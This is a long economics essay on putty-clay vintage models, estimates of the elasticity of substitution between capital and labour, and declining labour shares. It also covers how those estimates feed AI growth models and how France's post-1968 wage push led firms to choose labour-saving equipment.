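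At the time there was almost no statistical evidence on whether high wages speed up invention. Schiff (1961), in *Factor Substitution and the Composition of Input*, found only one empirical study of the question, from 1951, which reported little or no connection. Schiff, who worked for an American association of machinery makers, treated the adoption of machines already on the market as a separate question. Explaining adoption requires an account of what firms do with the machines they already have, rather than a theory of invention.

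### Choosing a machine, then living with it

Hicks had given a good informal account of this in another chapter of *The Theory of Wages*. When wages rise, an employer can dismiss a few marginal workers and drop a few barely profitable lines of business. The immediate loss of jobs is usually small because the employer has already committed capital to fixed plant. As the plant wears out, the employer can replace it with equipment that needs fewer people, or let it go and invest the money elsewhere. Hicks thought this delay explained why trade unionists saw so little connection between wages and unemployment. By the time the jobs disappeared, the wage rise was long past, and people blamed labour-saving machinery or bad management.

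The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen turned the idea into a formal model in 1959, and Salter developed his own version in the 1960 book. Bliss (1971) credits the American economist Edmund Phelps with the name "putty-clay". Before a firm builds a machine, it can choose any ratio of capital to labour that engineers know how to achieve, so the ratio is like putty. Once the machine is built, the ratio is fixed like fired clay, and the machine needs the same number of workers for the rest of its life. New ideas improve only the machines built after them. The equipment installed in one year is called a vintage, and an industry runs a mixture of vintages.

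The firm makes two decisions by different rules. Suppose a machine's output sells for R dollars a year after the cost of materials, the machine needs n workers, and the wage is w. Once the machine exists, its price is spent and cannot affect the decision to run it. What matters is

quasi-rent = R − wn

The owner keeps the machine running while its quasi-rent is positive and scraps it once the wage bill exceeds the revenue. The machine is worth building only if the quasi-rents over its whole life, discounted for interest, cover its price, and the best design leaves the largest surplus. The choice therefore depends on wages many years ahead, which the owner has to guess.

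Harcourt (1997), in *Pay Policy, Accumulation and Productivity*, explains the puzzle Salter wanted to solve, which was why most industries run obsolete machines next to modern ones. Competition pushes the product's price down until a new machine earns only a normal profit. At that price an old machine could never repay its cost, but firms can keep using it as long as its revenue covers wages and other running costs. The fine spinners' hand mules survived for decades because lower wages kept their quasi-rents positive.

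Salter wanted wages to follow productivity in the whole country. If each industry instead pays what it can afford, wages stay low in declining industries and their old machines stay in use, while growing industries have to pay more and so expand more slowly. Linking wages to national productivity would close the old plants sooner. Harcourt, who agrees, recalls that Salter supplied data and arguments for this view for a national wage case in Australia in the late 1950s. Bob Hawke, later prime minister, was the unions' advocate.

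### Twenty years of replacement

Suppose an industry has 100 of the machines described earlier, each with a crew of ten, for a total of 1,000 jobs. Every machine lasts exactly 20 years, and there are five of each age. Each machine's output sells for $800,000 a year, which just covers $500,000 in wages and the $300,000 cost of owning the machine.

Machine makers also sell a design that produces the same output with seven workers but costs $465,000 a year to own. At a wage of $50,000, the smaller crew saves $150,000, which is less than the extra $165,000 the machine costs, so nobody buys it. When wages rise by 20 per cent to $60,000, the smaller crew saves $180,000, and buyers then choose the second design for every new machine, without any new invention.

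The old machines still need ten workers each. In the first year five of them wear out, and the machines that replace them need 35 workers instead of 50. The same thing happens every year until the last old machine is gone.

| Years after the wage rise | Jobs | Fall in jobs | Fall for each 1% rise in wages | Measured σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 985 | 1.5% | 0.075% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 925 | 7.5% | 0.375% | 1.1 |
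| 10 | 850 | 15% | 0.75% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 700 | 30% | 1.5% | 4.4 |

The response after twenty years is twenty times the response after one, although the available technology never changed. The last column compares the growth in capital per worker with the rise in the wage, as if the whole industry had a single production function. It uses logarithms because the changes are large, and counts each machine at its yearly cost of ownership. An economist with one year of data would call capital and labour gross complements, since σ is below 1, but with five years of data would call them gross substitutes. In any year of the table, a strike by all the workers would stop all 100 machines.

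The long-run σ of 4.4 is far above most estimates for real economies, because a 30 per cent smaller crew is a very large response to a 20 per cent wage rise. If the new design reduced the crew by only 3 per cent, jobs would fall by 0.15 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in the end. The final fall would still be twenty times the first-year fall, because that ratio comes from the life of the machines.

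The table also assumes that output stays constant, which needs justification. A new machine and its crew now cost $885,000 a year, so the price of the product has to rise by about 11 per cent before anyone will replace a worn-out machine. If customers buy less at the higher price, the industry replaces fewer machines and cuts more jobs. Schiff used this to argue that a rise in wages stimulates investment much less than an equal percentage fall in the price of machines. Either change makes labour more expensive relative to capital, but cheaper machines also lower the price of the product and expand sales.

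At the new price, an old machine earns $285,000 a year more than its crew's wages, so its owner has no reason to scrap it but would not build another like it. The crew of a single plant could in principle push its wage up to $88,500 before the owner would do better to shut the machine down. Economists call it hold-up when workers capture the return on money the owner has already spent, and for some years it eliminates hardly any jobs.

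Owners also have to expect the higher wage to last. The second design gains $15,000 a year at a wage of $60,000 and loses $15,000 a year at $50,000. Ignoring interest, it pays only if the high wage lasts for more than half of the machine's life.

In the basic model, if wages fall back after ten years, firms return to the old design and the lost jobs slowly reappear. In 1969, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz gave a reason to doubt this. They argued that experience improves the technique a firm is using, and perhaps similar ones, but not techniques that nobody uses. If ten years of practice had reduced the extra cost of the second design from $165,000 to $145,000, firms would keep buying it even at the old wage of $50,000.

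The example also leaves out the possibility that the 300 people who lost their jobs might bring wages down. Johansen thought his approach would suit the study of "structural" unemployment. Casey (2024), in *Unemployment and the Direction of Technical Change*, takes up this suggestion with a model in which each piece of equipment needs a set number of workers and firms choose what to invent. In this model, labour-saving progress puts people out of work. Unemployment weakens workers' position in wage bargaining, and lower wages lead firms to put more research into making equipment cheaper, which creates jobs. The economy can settle at a constant rate of unemployment.

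If labour-saving research becomes permanently more productive in Casey's model, wages eventually grow faster, but unemployment ends up higher and labour's share lower. Growth slows at first because firms are directing research at saving labour while people who want work are idle. But Casey assumes that all equipment wears out within one period, so his model leaves out the slow replacement shown in the table.

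### The Le Chatelier principle

The table reflects a more general result from *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), where Samuelson showed that a firm's demand for an input responds to a small change in that input's price at least as strongly when more of the other inputs can adjust as when fewer can. He named this the Le Chatelier principle, after a French chemist who had studied how a system in equilibrium reacts to a disturbance.

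The principle holds whether more machinery raises or lowers the marginal product of labour. In both cases, when wages rise, the firm first hires fewer people and then adjusts its machinery in a way that reduces employment further. If more machinery raises the marginal product of labour, having fewer workers makes the machines worth less, so in time the firm buys fewer of them. That lowers the marginal product of the remaining workers, and the firm employs fewer still. If more machinery lowers the marginal product of labour, the firm buys more machines, which also reduces the number of workers it wants.

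The proof compares the profits of two firms, one free to change its capital and one stuck with the amount that was best at the original wage. At that wage the two firms earn the same, and at any other wage the flexible firm earns at least as much. Plotted against the wage, the flexible firm's profit curve therefore touches the other firm's curve at the original wage and lies on or above it everywhere else, so its slope changes faster there. The slope of each curve is minus the number of workers, because a one-dollar rise in the wage costs the firm one dollar for each person it employs. The flexible firm's employment therefore changes faster as the wage changes.

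Samuelson's result holds for small changes, but Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1996 that it can fail for large ones if machinery and labour switch from complements to substitutes along the way. The result also doesn't specify the length of the long run, which may be two years for a firm that leases its equipment and fifty for a railway. Equipment may not even be the slowest thing to change.

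### When the building is the fixed part

The economic historian Paul David described the slow electrification of American factories in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached half only in about 1920. Manufacturing productivity did not benefit much until the 1920s.

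The difficulty was how factories distributed power. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long iron shaft running through the building, usually near the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to each machine. The shafts and belts lost power along the way, so it made sense to pack machines closely around the shafts and stack them on several floors. Every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods up and down the building.

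At first, factory owners mostly kept shafts and belts and used electric motors to turn them. In group drive, each motor turned a section of shafting that served a group of machines. This saved some power but improved the factory's layout much less, since every machine still had to stand within reach of a belt. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without shafts to support, a building could be lighter and have only one floor. Managers could put the machines in the order in which the product moved through them, and they could stop one machine or department without stopping the others. Removing the belts also made room overhead for cranes.

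An owner with a sound four-storey mill had little reason to pull it down to adopt the new layout. David found that early users of the layout were mostly in fast-growing industries already putting up new buildings, such as tobacco, metal products, vehicles and electrical machinery. He linked about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors on individual machines. This is a statistical association, and industries modernising for other reasons would also have installed motors.

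In putty-clay terms, the building and the order of work were the clay, the fixed part. A study of factories in 1910 could have found many with new electric motors and about as many people carrying materials as before. Electricity could still replace those people later. Measuring the age of the machines would not have shown this, because the motors were new.

### Faster ways to adjust

Owners can also respond in ways that the twenty-year table leaves out, most of them quicker. For example, they can modify their existing machines. Suppose an automatic feeder costs $55,000 a year and does the work of one crew member. It loses money at the old wage but saves money at a wage of $60,000. If owners fit one to each of the 95 old machines in the first year, employment falls from 1,000 to 890 instead of 985. Putty-clay models exclude this response because they assume that a machine's crew never changes.

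Owners can also run the new machines day and night. The industry's five new machines then do the work of ten, so ten old machines can stop instead of five. Jobs fall by 3 per cent in the first year, twice as much as in the table. Higher pay for night work would reduce the saving.

Early scrapping can have a much larger effect. The table includes no early scrapping because all the old machines need the same crew and their revenue comfortably covers their wages. In Salter's model, older vintages are less efficient. Suppose the newest machine needs ten workers, each vintage needs 3 per cent more than the one a year newer, and each machine's output again sells for $800,000. At a wage of $50,000, owners run machines up to 15 years old, and the oldest has a wage bill of about $779,000. If the wage rises to $60,000 while foreign competition keeps the product's price unchanged, every machine more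 than nine years old loses money when it runs.

If there were equal numbers of machines of each age, owners would shut down six of the sixteen vintages, and about 43 per cent of the jobs would go at once. Output would fall by 38 per cent, so most of the job loss would come from producing less, and the rest from using fewer workers per unit of output. If the price could instead rise by the same 20 per cent as the wage, owners would close none of these machines early and would again wait for them to wear out.

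## Measuring how easily capital replaces labour, from 1961 to now

In the example of twenty years of replacement, the measured σ ranged from 0.23 to 4.4, depending on how long after the wage rise it was measured. Estimates for real economies have the same problem and several others. "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency" (1961), by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow, began this estimation in earnest and also brought the CES function into general use.

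The four economists compared wages and output per worker in 24 manufacturing industries across as many as 19 countries. If employers pay a wage w equal to labour's marginal product, the CES function implies

log(Y/L) = constant + σ log w

When wages are higher, employers give each worker more capital, and they add more when machines can easily replace people (a high σ). Where wages are 10 per cent higher, output per worker should therefore be about 5 per cent higher if σ is 0.5, and 10 per cent higher if σ is 1. The equation was convenient because it needed no figures for capital, which few countries had. The estimates of σ ran from 0.72 to 1.01, nearly all below 1. A separate calculation from American data for 1909 to 1949 gave 0.57.

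Comparing countries in this way assumes that they all use the same technology equally well. Suppose that σ is really 0.5, but that a country with 10 per cent higher wages also gets 6 per cent more output from the same capital and labour. Its output per worker will be about 8 per cent higher, so the estimate of σ will be about 0.8. If high-wage countries are also more efficient, the estimate is usually too close to 1.

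With data on capital, economists can work from the definition of σ directly. If r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, then

log(K/L) = constant + σ log(w/r)

log(rK/wL) = constant + (σ − 1) log(w/r)

The first equation uses quantities and the second uses spending, which gives the same information as income shares. If σ is 0.5, for example, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital lowers spending on capital by about 5 per cent relative to the wage bill.

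### Why yearly figures mislead

The constant in these equations stands for technology, which changes over time. Suppose wages double relative to the cost of capital over thirty years while labour's share of income stays the same. If inventions were neutral between capital and labour, σ was 1. If inventions saved labour, σ must have been below 1, with higher wages raising labour's share as fast as the inventions lowered it. Peter Diamond and colleagues proved in 1978 that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products cannot show which case is true without a further assumption. Estimates have varied with that assumption. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2020) lists one American estimate of 1 from 1976, which assumed neutral progress, and later ones of 0.5 to 0.9, which did not.

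The other difficulty is that firms adjust slowly. As in the replacement example, yearly figures mostly reflect firms that have not yet rebuilt anything, and many wage movements reverse before buying different machines would be profitable. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, tested how much this can distort an estimate by simulating an economy in which σ is 0.2 at first and 1 once firms have fully adjusted. An ordinary regression on the simulated data gave 0.6. An estimate of 0.6 from real data could therefore mean that σ is 0.6 at every horizon, or that it is much lower in the short run and much higher in the long run.

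Researchers have tried to get round this by averaging data over long periods, comparing places where wages have differed for decades, or studying only new equipment, as Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour did for Europe.

### What the reviews find

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, gathered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They used a regression to find which features of a study affected its estimate, and assumptions about technical change mattered most, which is consistent with Diamond's result. They estimate that the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy is between 0.45 and 0.87, and most of their estimates for single industries are not significantly different. They rejected an elasticity of 1 throughout.

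Where σ falls in that range makes a substantial difference to labour's share of income. In the strike example, where labour starts with 65 per cent of income, doubling the capital raises labour's share to 81 per cent if σ is 0.45 but only to 67 per cent if σ is 0.87.

In another review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues arrive at a still lower figure of 0.3. The 3,186 estimates they collected from 121 studies average 0.9, but they attribute this high average to publication bias (some results are more likely to be published than others), comparisons between countries, and equations that leave out the firm's choice of capital. The 0.3 figure corrects for all three. But differences between countries often last for decades, so removing them may also remove some of the best evidence on the long run. I think the two reviews are good evidence that most methods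 put σ below 1, but weak evidence of how far below.

### Building the figure up from factories

Oberfield and Raval built their estimate up from individual American factories rather than from national time series. They used a manufacturing census that covers more than 180,000 plants every five years.

They first compared plants in the same industry in places with different wages, after adjusting the wages for workers' education and experience. Local wage differences last (the correlation between local wages in 1990 and 2000 was 0.93), so plants had time to choose equipment to suit them. If plants everywhere pay about the same for machinery, the spending equation above gives σ − 1. They estimated a plant-level σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

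Wages might be high in a place because its factories are unusual, which would distort the estimates. The two economists therefore repeated the estimation using only wage differences they could link to outside causes, such as a pleasant climate, which makes people willing to work for less, or the growth of other local industries. These estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.6.

An industry can replace labour with capital even if no plant changes its methods, because customers can switch to plants that already use more machinery. Consider two plants that each spend the same amount on capital and labour together. One spends 20 per cent of it on capital and the other 50 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in wages adds 8 per cent to this part of the first plant's costs but only 5 per cent to the second's, so the second can undercut the first and take some of its sales. Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects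 as

σ(industry) = (1 − χ) × σ(plant) + χ × ε

Here ε measures how strongly spending moves towards plants whose costs have risen less. The weight χ measures how much plants differ in their capital shares. It is the size-weighted variance of those shares divided by α(1−α), where α is the industry's overall capital share. χ is 0 if all plants use the same mix of capital and labour, and 1 if some use only capital and the rest only labour. The two plants in the example give a χ of about 0.1, which was also the average for American industries in 1987.

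A 1 per cent rise in a plant's price reduces its sales by 3 to 7 per cent, depending on the industry. But materials make up about half of costs, so wages have less effect on prices, and after allowing for this ε averages 2.9. With a plant-level σ of 0.43, the industry figure is 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.68. A similar step from industries to manufacturing as a whole raises this only slightly, to 0.72 for 1987, because industries differ less in their capital shares than plants do and customers switch between industries less readily. The paper's overall estimate, across years and methods, is 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970.

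They also followed the same plants over time, relating each plant's capital per worker to current wages and to its capital per worker five and ten years earlier. The immediate response implied a σ of 0.21 and the full response 0.34. The full response is larger, as expected, but the gap is far smaller than the twentyfold gap in the replacement example. These figures leave out labour-intensive plants that close and capital-intensive ones that open. Using them as a lower limit, Oberfield and Raval get an average range of 0.35 to 0.65 for manufacturing.

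### Cheaper machines and the labour share

A σ below 1 makes the fall in labour's share harder to explain, because more capital per worker should then have raised that share. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Neiman and Karabarbounis (2014) estimated σ at about 1.25. They compared trends across countries over 15 years or more and found that labour's share had fallen further where investment goods had become cheaper faster.

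Each 1 per cent fall in the cost of capital raises capital's share of income by σ − 1 per cent. After 1980 the price of investment goods fell by roughly a tenth per decade relative to consumer goods, largely because of computers. If σ is 1.25, a total fall of a quarter would raise capital's share from 36 to nearly 39 per cent. Labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell from about 64 to 59 per cent, so cheaper machines would account for about half of the decline. *Trends in Factor Shares* reports that most of the decline happened within industries, so changes in the mix of industries are a poor alternative explanation.

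Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, object to using the price of machines to measure the cost of capital, because that cost also depends on interest rates. In the standard growth model, interest rates are higher while consumption is growing. Consumption grows for years after machines become cheaper, so the cost of capital falls more slowly than the price of machines. A researcher whose data start late in this process will see almost steady machine prices and a falling labour share, and wrongly conclude that firms respond very strongly to small price changes. When Glover and Short allowed for consumption growth, their average estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 0.973, which they could not distinguish from 1. At 0.973, cheaper machines would have raised labour's share very slightly.

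Their objection can't explain the whole disagreement. By their own analysis, leaving out consumption growth pushes the estimate further from 1 but doesn't move it from one side of 1 to the other. In their main sample, omitting consumption growth lowered the estimate. Some of the gap between 0.973 and 1.25 must therefore come from differences in the data and the countries covered.

In *Recent Declines in Labor's Share in US Income*, Lawrence (2015) explains the fall in labour's share with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) below 1. He argues that technical progress has increased the effective labour each worker supplies so much that capital has become scarcer relative to effective labour, even though there are more machines per person.

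Oberfield and Raval also reject cheap capital as the cause, at least in American manufacturing, where labour's share fell from about 73 per cent in 1970 to 55 per cent in 2011. Wages rose relative to the cost of capital, which, given their estimate of σ, should have raised labour's share. They estimate that a shift in demand away from labour lowered its share by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, and that the change in relative prices offset part of this fall. The shift is a residual, so it includes offshoring and higher profit margins as well as automation. I find their evidence more convincing than the comparison of countries, because plants in one industry and country have more in common than whole economies do. The comparison of countries is also open to Acemoglu and Restrepo's objection that automation can look like a high σ, since countries that bought many computers may have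 used them for new tasks.

### The long run as a choice among techniques

An economy can have a σ well above that of any machine in it. Hendrik Houthakker showed this in 1955 with a model industry in which every production unit needs fixed amounts of capital and labour, so each unit has a σ of zero. When wages rise, the units that use the most labour become unprofitable and shut down, which shifts the industry's average mix towards capital. If the units' efficiencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which very efficient units are rare, the industry as a whole has a σ of 1.

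Charles Jones applied the idea to a single firm in 2005. In his model, a firm knows many techniques, each allowing little or no substitution, and picks the best one for current prices. It can switch techniques over time, so its long-run production function is their envelope, a curve that touches each technique at the prices where that technique is best. The two machine designs in the replacement example formed a crude envelope. Neither allowed any change in its crew, but switching from one to the other produced the σ of 4.4. If good ideas also follow Pareto distributions, Jones's firm has a long-run σ of 1.

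León-Ledesma and Satchi turned this into a model that is easier to use. Output is

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and the firm chooses A and B, the efficiency of capital and of labour, as well as K and L. Better use of one means worse use of the other. In their main case, the available designs satisfy A^α × B^(1−α) = X, where X is the general level of technology.

Suppose α is 0.35 and labour currently receives 75 per cent of income. A design with 1 per cent higher B adds 0.75 per cent to output, but its A is about 1.86 per cent lower (0.65 divided by 0.35), which reduces output by 0.46 per cent. The firm therefore gains by switching. Each switch reduces labour's share, because the σ of each design is below 1. The firm keeps changing its design until labour receives 65 per cent, whatever the amount of capital, so the long-run σ is 1. This resembles Kennedy's theory of invention, except that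 the firm chooses among designs that already exist.

Changing the design costs some output, so the firm does it slowly, and σ stays below 1 in the meantime. With these costs, the model reproduces a pattern in American data since 1948, in which labour's share tends to fall in booms but not over longer cycles. The long-run σ of 1 is an assumption, chosen because income shares looked roughly constant over most of the twentieth century. With a differently shaped set of designs, the model would give a long-run σ above 1.

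American plants that had faced high local wages for many years still showed an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of about 0.3 to 0.5, which seems to count against a long-run value of 1. But plants in high-wage and low-wage areas buy from the same machine makers, so comparing them can't capture what those makers would design if wages rose everywhere. When Oberfield and Raval added this response to a model, the long-run σ moved from their estimate towards 1 but did not exceed it.

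### Old estimates and new machines

These estimates describe how firms chose among existing techniques. A factory in an expensive city in 1987 could buy more of the machines then on sale, but not a machine for a task that no machine could yet perform. Its choices are therefore poor evidence of whether engineers would later build one. When engineers do build such a machine, the weights in the CES function change, but σ may stay the same.

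Predicting labour's share of income from σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, can produce large errors. An economist in 1970 who knew σ exactly and correctly foresaw wages rising relative to the cost of capital would have predicted a higher labour share in American manufacturing by 2011, but it fell by 18 percentage points. A σ above 1 would not have been a warning of automation either.

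*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, always stays below 1, so a shortage of work on one task holds back the rest. Each 1 per cent advance in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, by a percentage set separately from σ. Machines can therefore replace people in most research tasks without any change in σ.

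National estimates also combine so many kinds of capital, including buildings, lorries and software, that they reveal little about AI in particular, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out. The review criticises more detailed estimates too, which link particular machines to particular occupations, because they treat substitution as a fixed property of technology when it depends partly on how firms organise work.

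Models of AI and growth use the old estimates anyway, for lack of better ones. *GATE* (2025), a model from the AI research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in computing leads to automation and growth. It assumes that the share of tasks AI can perform rises with the computing power used to train it, so it uses σ only to determine how much the tasks that still need people limit total output.

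To set how easily one labour task can substitute for another, GATE takes Knoblach and colleagues' range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, converts both ends to values of ρ, and averages them to get about −0.65, or a σ of 0.61. (The average is closer to −0.69, which makes little difference.) But Knoblach and colleagues measured substitution between capital and labour, which need not be similar to substitution between labour tasks. A hospital might find it easy to replace porters with equipment but impossible to make up for a shortage of surgeons with more porters. For substitution between ordinary capital and the combined labour tasks, which is closer to what Knoblach and colleagues measured, GATE assumes a σ of 1, a value they rejected.

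The value chosen for σ greatly affects how much AI adds to the labour input. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of all tasks, while people remain evenly spread over the others. Under GATE's formula, the combined labour input becomes 1.4 times as large if σ is 0.45, 1.9 times at the default setting, and about 15 times if σ is 0.87. Epoch AI lets users change the setting and acknowledges that a single constant is too simple, since the ways people and AI complement each other will probably change over time.

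Other models also rely on existing estimates of σ. In the three-input model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI lowers wages only if σ between AI and workers exceeds about 3. The paper calls such a high value "empirically implausible" because it is well above standard estimates, but those estimates are mostly for ordinary capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* is more careful, citing Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7 but noting that the figure does not specifically concern AI. Forecasts of labour's share under full automation also depend heavily on σ.

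The closest thing to a direct estimate is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which studies four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The paper tests whether more research labour could make up for a shortage of compute, the processing power that researchers use for experiments. If it could, AI systems doing research might improve AI very quickly even without more chips. Whitfill and Wu used the first capital equation above to relate compute per employee to wages relative to the price of compute.

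This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. But experiments near the frontier need more compute as the leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a company could run, instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same hiring decisions imply opposite answers because compute became much cheaper over the period, while a frontier experiment became more expensive.

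I would put little weight on either number. The study has only 27 observations, and it had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models, a ratio from one report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation in the second calculation, and the estimate depends only on how the number of employees changed. The study also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025, so it measured substitution between computing and human researchers, not how easily AI replaces them. More than a year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still cites the study on whether compute could become a bottleneck, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for AI and workers in the wider economy.

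## Europe's wage push after 1968 and the turn away from labour

Workers can bargain for higher pay once a firm has installed its equipment. A firm that expects this may choose equipment that needs fewer workers, even if it costs more. Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, usually leave out this bargaining because they take the wage as given when a firm chooses its equipment. In the late 1960s and 1970s, workers in much of Western Europe won large pay rises and stronger legal protection. Economists still disagree about whether employers responded by choosing labour-saving equipment.

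### Hold-up in numbers

Suppose a product earns a firm 180. The firm can make it with a manned machine, which costs 100 and needs one worker who could earn 60 elsewhere, or with an automatic machine, which costs 170 and needs no worker. If the firm can hire the worker for 60, the manned machine leaves a profit of 20 and the automatic one 10, so the firm buys the manned machine.

Now suppose that the firm and the worker settle the wage only after the firm has bought the machine, and that the machine is useless without this worker. The firm cannot get its 100 back, so they bargain over the quasi-rent, which is the revenue of 180 minus the 60 the worker could earn elsewhere. If they split this 120 equally, the wage is 120. The firm keeps 60 from a machine that cost 100, so it loses 40. A firm that foresees this buys the automatic machine instead and earns 10.

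The worker then earns 60 elsewhere, and the firm makes 10 instead of 20. Both would do better if the worker could commit in advance to accepting 65, but once the machine is in place, the worker would have an incentive to ask for more. The worker could instead pay the firm 55 before it buys the manned machine. That would leave the firm with 15 and the worker with 65, but few workers have that much money.

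Hold-up also requires the worker to be hard to replace. If the firm could immediately hire someone else for 60, the first worker could not get more. If a replacement costs the firm 30 in training, legal procedures and lost output, the two sides bargain over only that 30. The wage is 75, and the manned machine earns 5. If a replacement costs more than 20, the automatic machine is the better choice. A law that makes dismissal slow and expensive can therefore change which machine a firm buys, even if the firm never dismisses anyone.

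### France after May 1968

In *Jobless growth*, Caballero and Hammour (1998) applied this idea to France. In May 1968, student revolts led to a general strike of 9 million employees that paralysed the economy. The Grenelle accords, signed that month, brought large pay rises, including 35 per cent on the minimum wage. A 1973 law required employers to have a "real and serious" reason for dismissing anyone, and from 1975 they also needed official permission to dismiss workers on economic grounds. The labour inspector handling a request could enforce the whole labour code against the firm, not just the dismissal rules.

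François Mitterrand's government, elected in 1981, raised the minimum wage by about 40 per cent in under two years, shortened the working week and restricted temporary contracts. In 1986 a new government abolished the requirement that employers get official permission for layoffs, but later governments of both left and right changed little.

| | Late 1960s to 1974 | 1974 to early 1980s | Early 1980s to 1995 |
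|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | about 67% | peak of about 72% | fell to 62% |
| Wages | grew fast | grew fast | grew slowly |
| Profit rate | healthy | fell sharply | recovered |
| Unemployment | about 3% | rose | rose above 10% |

The rise in unemployment paused only in the late 1980s, when the economy was expanding. Capital in French business grew from about 2.5 times annual output in the early 1970s to 2.8 times in the early 1990s, while the American ratio hardly changed.

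Unemployment rose in the 1970s and kept rising in the 1980s. In the 1970s wages grew faster than productivity, which seemed to explain the rise because employers could not afford as many workers. This explanation did not fit the 1980s, when wages grew more slowly than productivity and profits recovered.

### A model of the wage push

Caballero and Hammour built a model to explain this, using putty-clay machines, which need a fixed crew once built. The parameter σ measures how easily a firm can choose a design that uses less labour before it invests. After the firm invests, workers receive what they could expect elsewhere plus half the quasi-rent. New machines must earn a fixed return of 6 per cent because investors can put their money in other countries, but the labour force cannot leave.

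The wage push consists of four changes to French institutions. The cost of dismissing a worker rises from 1.9 to 4.4 months' pay. The share of an investment that a firm loses when a worker leaves rises from nothing to about 3 per cent. Unemployment benefits rise from 25 to 37 per cent of a worker's expected income, and payroll taxes from 26 to 39 per cent. The changes come as surprises in 1968, 1975, 1981 and 1986.

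Workers gain at first because owners can neither withdraw the money they have put into machines nor run those machines with fewer people. But new machines no longer earn 6 per cent, so firms hire less and unemployment rises. Anyone who leaves a job then takes longer to find another, which weakens workers' bargaining position. Unemployment has to keep rising until new investment is worthwhile again. Meanwhile, firms can gradually switch to machines that need fewer workers.

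The simulation compares the economy before the wage push with two long-run outcomes, one in which firms must keep the old design and one in which they can choose a new one.

| | Before | After, design fixed | After, design adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 2.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 69.2% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| Pay per worker, relative to trend | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.689 |
| Capital / yearly output | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
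| Age at which firms scrap machines | 16.3 years | 17.5 years | 20.8 years |

If the design is fixed, workers who keep their jobs end up slightly better paid and labour's share rises. If firms can change the design, unemployment is about the same, but workers lose their gains in pay and labour's share falls well below its starting point. In that case, labour's share first rises and then falls, although nothing has reversed the wage push. European wage growth could therefore have slowed in the 1980s without labour markets becoming more flexible.

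Caballero and Hammour set the size of the changes to make unemployment rise to 12 per cent, so that rise is not a prediction. The labour share is a better test. It ends close to the French figure of 62 per cent, but only with σ set to 6, a value they chose because their argument needed a lot of substitution.

Firms buy more capital because labour is expensive, yet pay per worker ends up lower. One reason is that dismissal costs make labour more expensive for firms but do not reach workers as pay. Another is that high unemployment makes people willing to work for less, so firms can keep machines running for about 21 years instead of 16. The oldest machines can only support low wages, which lowers the average. Using each machine for longer also gives firms more time to recover the cost of the extra capital.

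In this model, higher benefits and payroll taxes strengthen workers' bargaining position only when a firm would lose something by letting a worker go. If workers were easy to replace, neither would cause any unemployment. Caballero and Hammour therefore thought that reforms should start with the costs of dismissal.

Robert Hall (1998), in a comment on *Jobless growth*, pointed out that economists disagreed about the assumption that neither side can commit to a wage. Some research assumes that employers can make binding promises, for example never to cut pay, so that workers will accept the cost of moving to a new city. If French firms and unions could have made such promises, they could have avoided much of the hold-up. Caballero and Hammour share the opposing view that such promises are not believable because both sides will renegotiate whenever this makes them better off.

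Hall also asked why unions would push for rules that raise unemployment and bring almost no benefit to future workers. One of his answers was that the people employed when the rules arrive gain from them. In the hold-up example, a worker already running a manned machine can raise the wage from 60 to 120, but the firm then buys an automatic machine instead of hiring the next worker.

### Blanchard's second shift

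Blanchard's *Revisiting European Unemployment* (1997), an abridged version of his paper "The Medium Run", gave a similar account of the years up to the mid-1980s. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s but wages did not adjust, so profits fell. Firms then invested less and moved away from labour. Blanchard put more weight than Caballero and Hammour on the productivity slowdown and less on new laws. In both accounts, workers gained first and most of the job losses came years later.

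By Blanchard's measure, the share of French business income going to capital rose from 29 per cent in 1981 to 40 per cent in 1995. To see whether this could be a delayed response to the wage push, he simulated such a push with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) at 1 and at 2. With σ at 2, capital's share rose above its starting point for a while, but by so little that the result was hard to distinguish from the one with σ at 1.

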